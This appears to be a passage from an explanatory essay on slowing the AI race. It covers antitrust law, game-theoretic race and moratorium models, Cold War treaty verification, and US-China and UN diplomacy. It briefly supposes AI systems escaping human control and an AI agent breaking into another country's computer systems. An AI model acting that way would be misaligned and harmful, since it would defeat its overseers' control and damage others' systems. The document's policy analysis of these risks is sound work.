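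Gan notes that guidance from the US Department of Justice applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and work on technical standards. A shared method for testing whether a model can escape its controls would fit this approach fairly well. A promise to delay research is harder to fit because the law behind the guidance, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, generally does not cover agreements that restrict what members of a venture may research outside it.

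Rivals that agree to slow down can face antitrust action, as carmakers have. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit the cleaning of diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Those agreements slowed technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI companies would say they were slowing a technology that endangers it.

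That difference might not persuade an American court. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument, because companies cannot defend an agreement under the Sherman Act by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would risk making the same argument. They would have a better case for a narrow safety standard that left companies free to compete once they had met it.

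Even the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring about the companies' promise to meet regularly to set standards. Such meetings could also give them a chance to discuss prices or release dates. Gan supports treating rules on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but his model doesn't include prices, so it cannot show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

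A law setting the limit would avoid most of this problem, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. American companies are also generally allowed to lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition. Amodei's route is therefore legally safer than OpenAI's, unless Congress or the antitrust authorities first approve an agreement between the companies.

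## What can be done when the racers are states?

A government can make every company on its territory follow the same rule, but there is no world government to do the same to states. If the United States limits how fast its companies develop a technology, Chinese companies remain free to continue. A state can refuse to sign a treaty and can usually withdraw from one it has signed. The UN Security Council can impose binding measures, but any of five countries, including the United States and China, can veto them.

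States may also have more to fear from losing than companies do. When a company loses a race, it may go bankrupt, but its employees can find other jobs. A state that falls behind in a race for a new weapon may fear attack or domination, and so accept dangers that a company would refuse.

### Deploying before the risk is understood

President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This let them respond even if they lost contact with him, but he knew it also made an accidental nuclear war more likely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) uses this example to introduce a model of states that must choose between power and safety.

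Two states compete to be the first to use a technology that would give one of them a decisive advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level at the end of each period. A state at the top level can use the technology safely and is sure to succeed. A state at the middle level can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A state at the lowest level can only wait or gamble on a crude version.

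In the model, a state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, 0 if it wins the race, and minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1, if it loses. The table applies the model's equations to two of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with the leader at the middle level and the laggard at the lowest. Each state has a 25 percent chance of moving up in each period, and using the weaker, better-understood version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster.

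| Risk of disaster each time a state uses its most powerful version | Chance that the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.3 | Chance that the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 22% | 4% | 24% |

With an enmity of 0.6, the laggard gambles in all three rows. The leader then uses its most powerful version too, partly to win before the laggard causes a disaster. With an enmity of 0.3, both states do this only when the risk is 16 percent. At 18 percent, the laggard waits and the leader uses the weaker version. At 22 percent, both wait, and if the laggard catches up, both use only the weaker version.

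Making a technology safer can therefore make a race more dangerous. If research lowers the risk in the table from 22 to 16 percent, two moderately hostile states become willing to use versions they had avoided, and the chance of disaster rises from 4 to 17 percent. Between very hostile states, which were already using those versions, the same research lowers the chance of disaster from 24 to 17 percent. Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes wait to share safety findings until they can make a powerful weapon much safer. A small improvement might, for example, persuade armies to field fully autonomous weapons that they now consider too unreliable.

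How a laggard behaves also depends on how far behind it is. If even a reckless attempt would almost certainly fail, it does better to wait. The most dangerous laggard is very hostile and just capable enough to win by gambling. Suppose states learn very slowly, and each attempt by the laggard has a 2 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. By the model's equations, the laggard gambles only if losing would be at least 86 percent as bad as the disaster. If losing would be 95 percent as bad (an enmity of 0.95), the race has about a 44 percent chance of ending in disaster while the laggard is behind. That chance falls to 7 percent if the laggard catches up, because it can then use a safer version. With an enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits, and the chance of disaster is about 7 percent whether or not it catches up.

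Other countries might therefore make a race safer by helping a desperate laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may work better to reduce enmity by creating institutions that build trust, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying a very risky technology, than to change the gap. In their model, lower enmity never increases the danger. All these figures describe the safest equilibrium the states could reach, and the model leaves out states that consider losing worse than a shared disaster.

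### When would both states rather pause?

Some researchers want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically important work. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would stop its development out of self-interest. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a ban.

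If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, and this adds 0.15 to its position in the contest. When σ is 0.1, a racing state therefore beats an equally capable state that pauses 82 percent of the time.

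A safe victory is worth 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so it gets nothing if W is 1. Both states lose C if there is a catastrophe. The table gives a state's expected payoff when the two are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
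| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

In the model, a state does better to race whatever its rival does when C is below about 1.6. When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, it does better to copy its rival, so both may pause or both may race. Above about 8.9, it does better to pause even if its rival races.

Between those two values, a state's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. When C is 5, it should pause if it thinks there is at least a 20 percent chance that its rival will too. When C is 2, it needs to be about 79 percent sure.

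A clear lead makes a pause easier to reach. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states chose the same policy. It would then pause whatever its rival did once C exceeded about 1.4, because it could expect to win without taking risks. The laggard has more to gain from cutting corners, so it would keep racing until C exceeded 3.6. Above that value, both would pause without needing to trust each other, whereas equally matched states would need a C of at least 8.9.

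Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also helps, because it makes speed matter less. Doubling this uncertainty, σ, from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. If σ stays at 0.1 but the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues chose after reviewing surveys of researchers. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. The table shows how other risk values change the thresholds for equal states.

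| Risk accepted by a racing state | Its chance of beating a state that pauses | Both can keep to a pause if C exceeds | Each pauses whatever its rival does if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 95% | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| 5%, with the same speed advantage as at 15% | 82% | 6.8 | 32.1 |

The first three rows show that, surprisingly, the more dangerous racing is, the harder it is to persuade a state to pause alone, because one number in the model sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it. The last row sets them separately. If racing carried only a 5 percent risk but still gave an 82 percent chance of beating a state that paused, a catastrophe would have to be more than four times as bad as in the original case for a mutual pause to last.

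The model's "pause" also differs from a real moratorium, because one of the two states still wins when both pause, and it wins with no risk. The model therefore compares racing with slow, perfectly safe development. If a ban meant that nobody built superintelligence, neither state would get the prize or have to fear the other's victory, and the model includes no payoff for that outcome.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

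A state that needs to be 79 percent sure its rival will comply cannot rely on a promise alone. Two Cold War treaties show how important it is that the parties can detect cheating.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could check compliance from outside each other's territory, because instruments can detect the radioactive debris, flashes, sound waves or shock waves from such tests far away. The treaty left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. American negotiators wanted seven inspections a year to check for them, but the Soviet Union would accept only three.

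The three governments stopped testing in the atmosphere. Some of their underground tests later leaked debris across borders, which the treaty also prohibited, but other countries could often detect the leaks. The treaty did not end the arms race, since the United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand underground tests. France and China did not sign and continued to test in the atmosphere for years.

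The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of an entire class of weapons but included no inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped run the Soviet programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet violation.

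The treaties differed in more than verification. Members of the test ban had less reason to cheat because they could still test underground. Biological laboratories are also difficult to inspect, because the same equipment can produce both vaccines and weapons.

An agreement on AI would have some features of both cases. Satellites can find the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city, but cannot show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a more powerful model. Inspectors would need access to the buildings or to reliable records of what the chips had done, and could still miss software improvements that needed little computing power.

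### Does restraint hand the lead to a rival?

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argues that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It notes that shortly after a public call for a ban in October 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

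In the moratorium model, this argument is strong when rivals are evenly matched. If one of two equal states pauses alone, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 12 percent, because the other state will probably win and is still taking shortcuts on safety. By pausing alone, a government that considered a rival's victory disastrous would give up a lot for a small gain in safety.

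The argument is weaker for a state with a clear lead. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time in an equal contest, pausing alone lowers its chance to 62 percent, so it remains the favourite. The risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 6 percent. How much a country can slow down and still be the favourite therefore depends on the size of its lead, and American officials and experts describe the US lead over China differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

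Not all domestic rules slow a country down. Requiring better security against theft can protect its lead, because a rival that steals an AI model saves the time and money needed to develop it.

The opposing view is that rivals share an interest in avoiding disaster, since an AI system that escaped human control could harm both countries, whichever one built it. Each would then benefit from the other's caution. This makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee one. When C is 5 in the moratorium model, both states would be far better off pausing, yet both race if neither trusts the other. They may also disagree about the danger, and a government that considers a catastrophe very unlikely has little reason to stop.

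A state can slow a rival without slowing itself by restricting the rival's access to chips. On 16 November the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In Stafford and colleagues' model, such limits make a race safer if the laggard gives up, but more dangerous if it becomes desperate and can still gamble. They may also increase hostility. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

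### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in wording. The White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", and promised the next exchange by November, while China promised it in November.

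Before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new safeguards because he wanted to keep America's lead.

The clearest result from Shenzhen was an agreement between Trump and Xi, reported by Bessent, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a similar statement about the use of nuclear weapons. The new principle is broader, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI, and nobody has explained how one side could check that the other is following it.

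The leaders did not settle what other safeguards they wanted. Trump told NBC that both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Public accounts of the summit do not make clear whether officials also held a separate meeting of the new dialogue.

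The incident channel still lacks public rules. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy interviewed by VOA, said both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. One likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent that broke into computer systems in the other country.

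Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It could also give both governments a better idea of how dangerous the technology is, and their willingness to pause depends on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be. But a government might hesitate to report an incident that revealed how advanced its systems were. McGuire suggests the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can achieve for now.

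### Proposals for a global pact

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree on a common framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants it within a year. The framework would include independent testing of powerful models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Each country could design its own rules as long as they were compatible with the others'.

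The proposal is much weaker than a moratorium. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The summit also left out military uses of AI. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to the plan. An agreement could cover most of the world's countries but not these two leading racers.

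Others want governments to go further. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence without waiting for another warning. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister have called for control of the most advanced AI models, and 32 states and the European Commission have signed their call.

Countries outside the race have some power over companies that want to sell to them. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, French President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his call for AI security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. A large group of countries could make refusal expensive for a company that depends on foreign customers. The threat would have much less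 effect on a military laboratory, or on a company whose government would buy everything it made.
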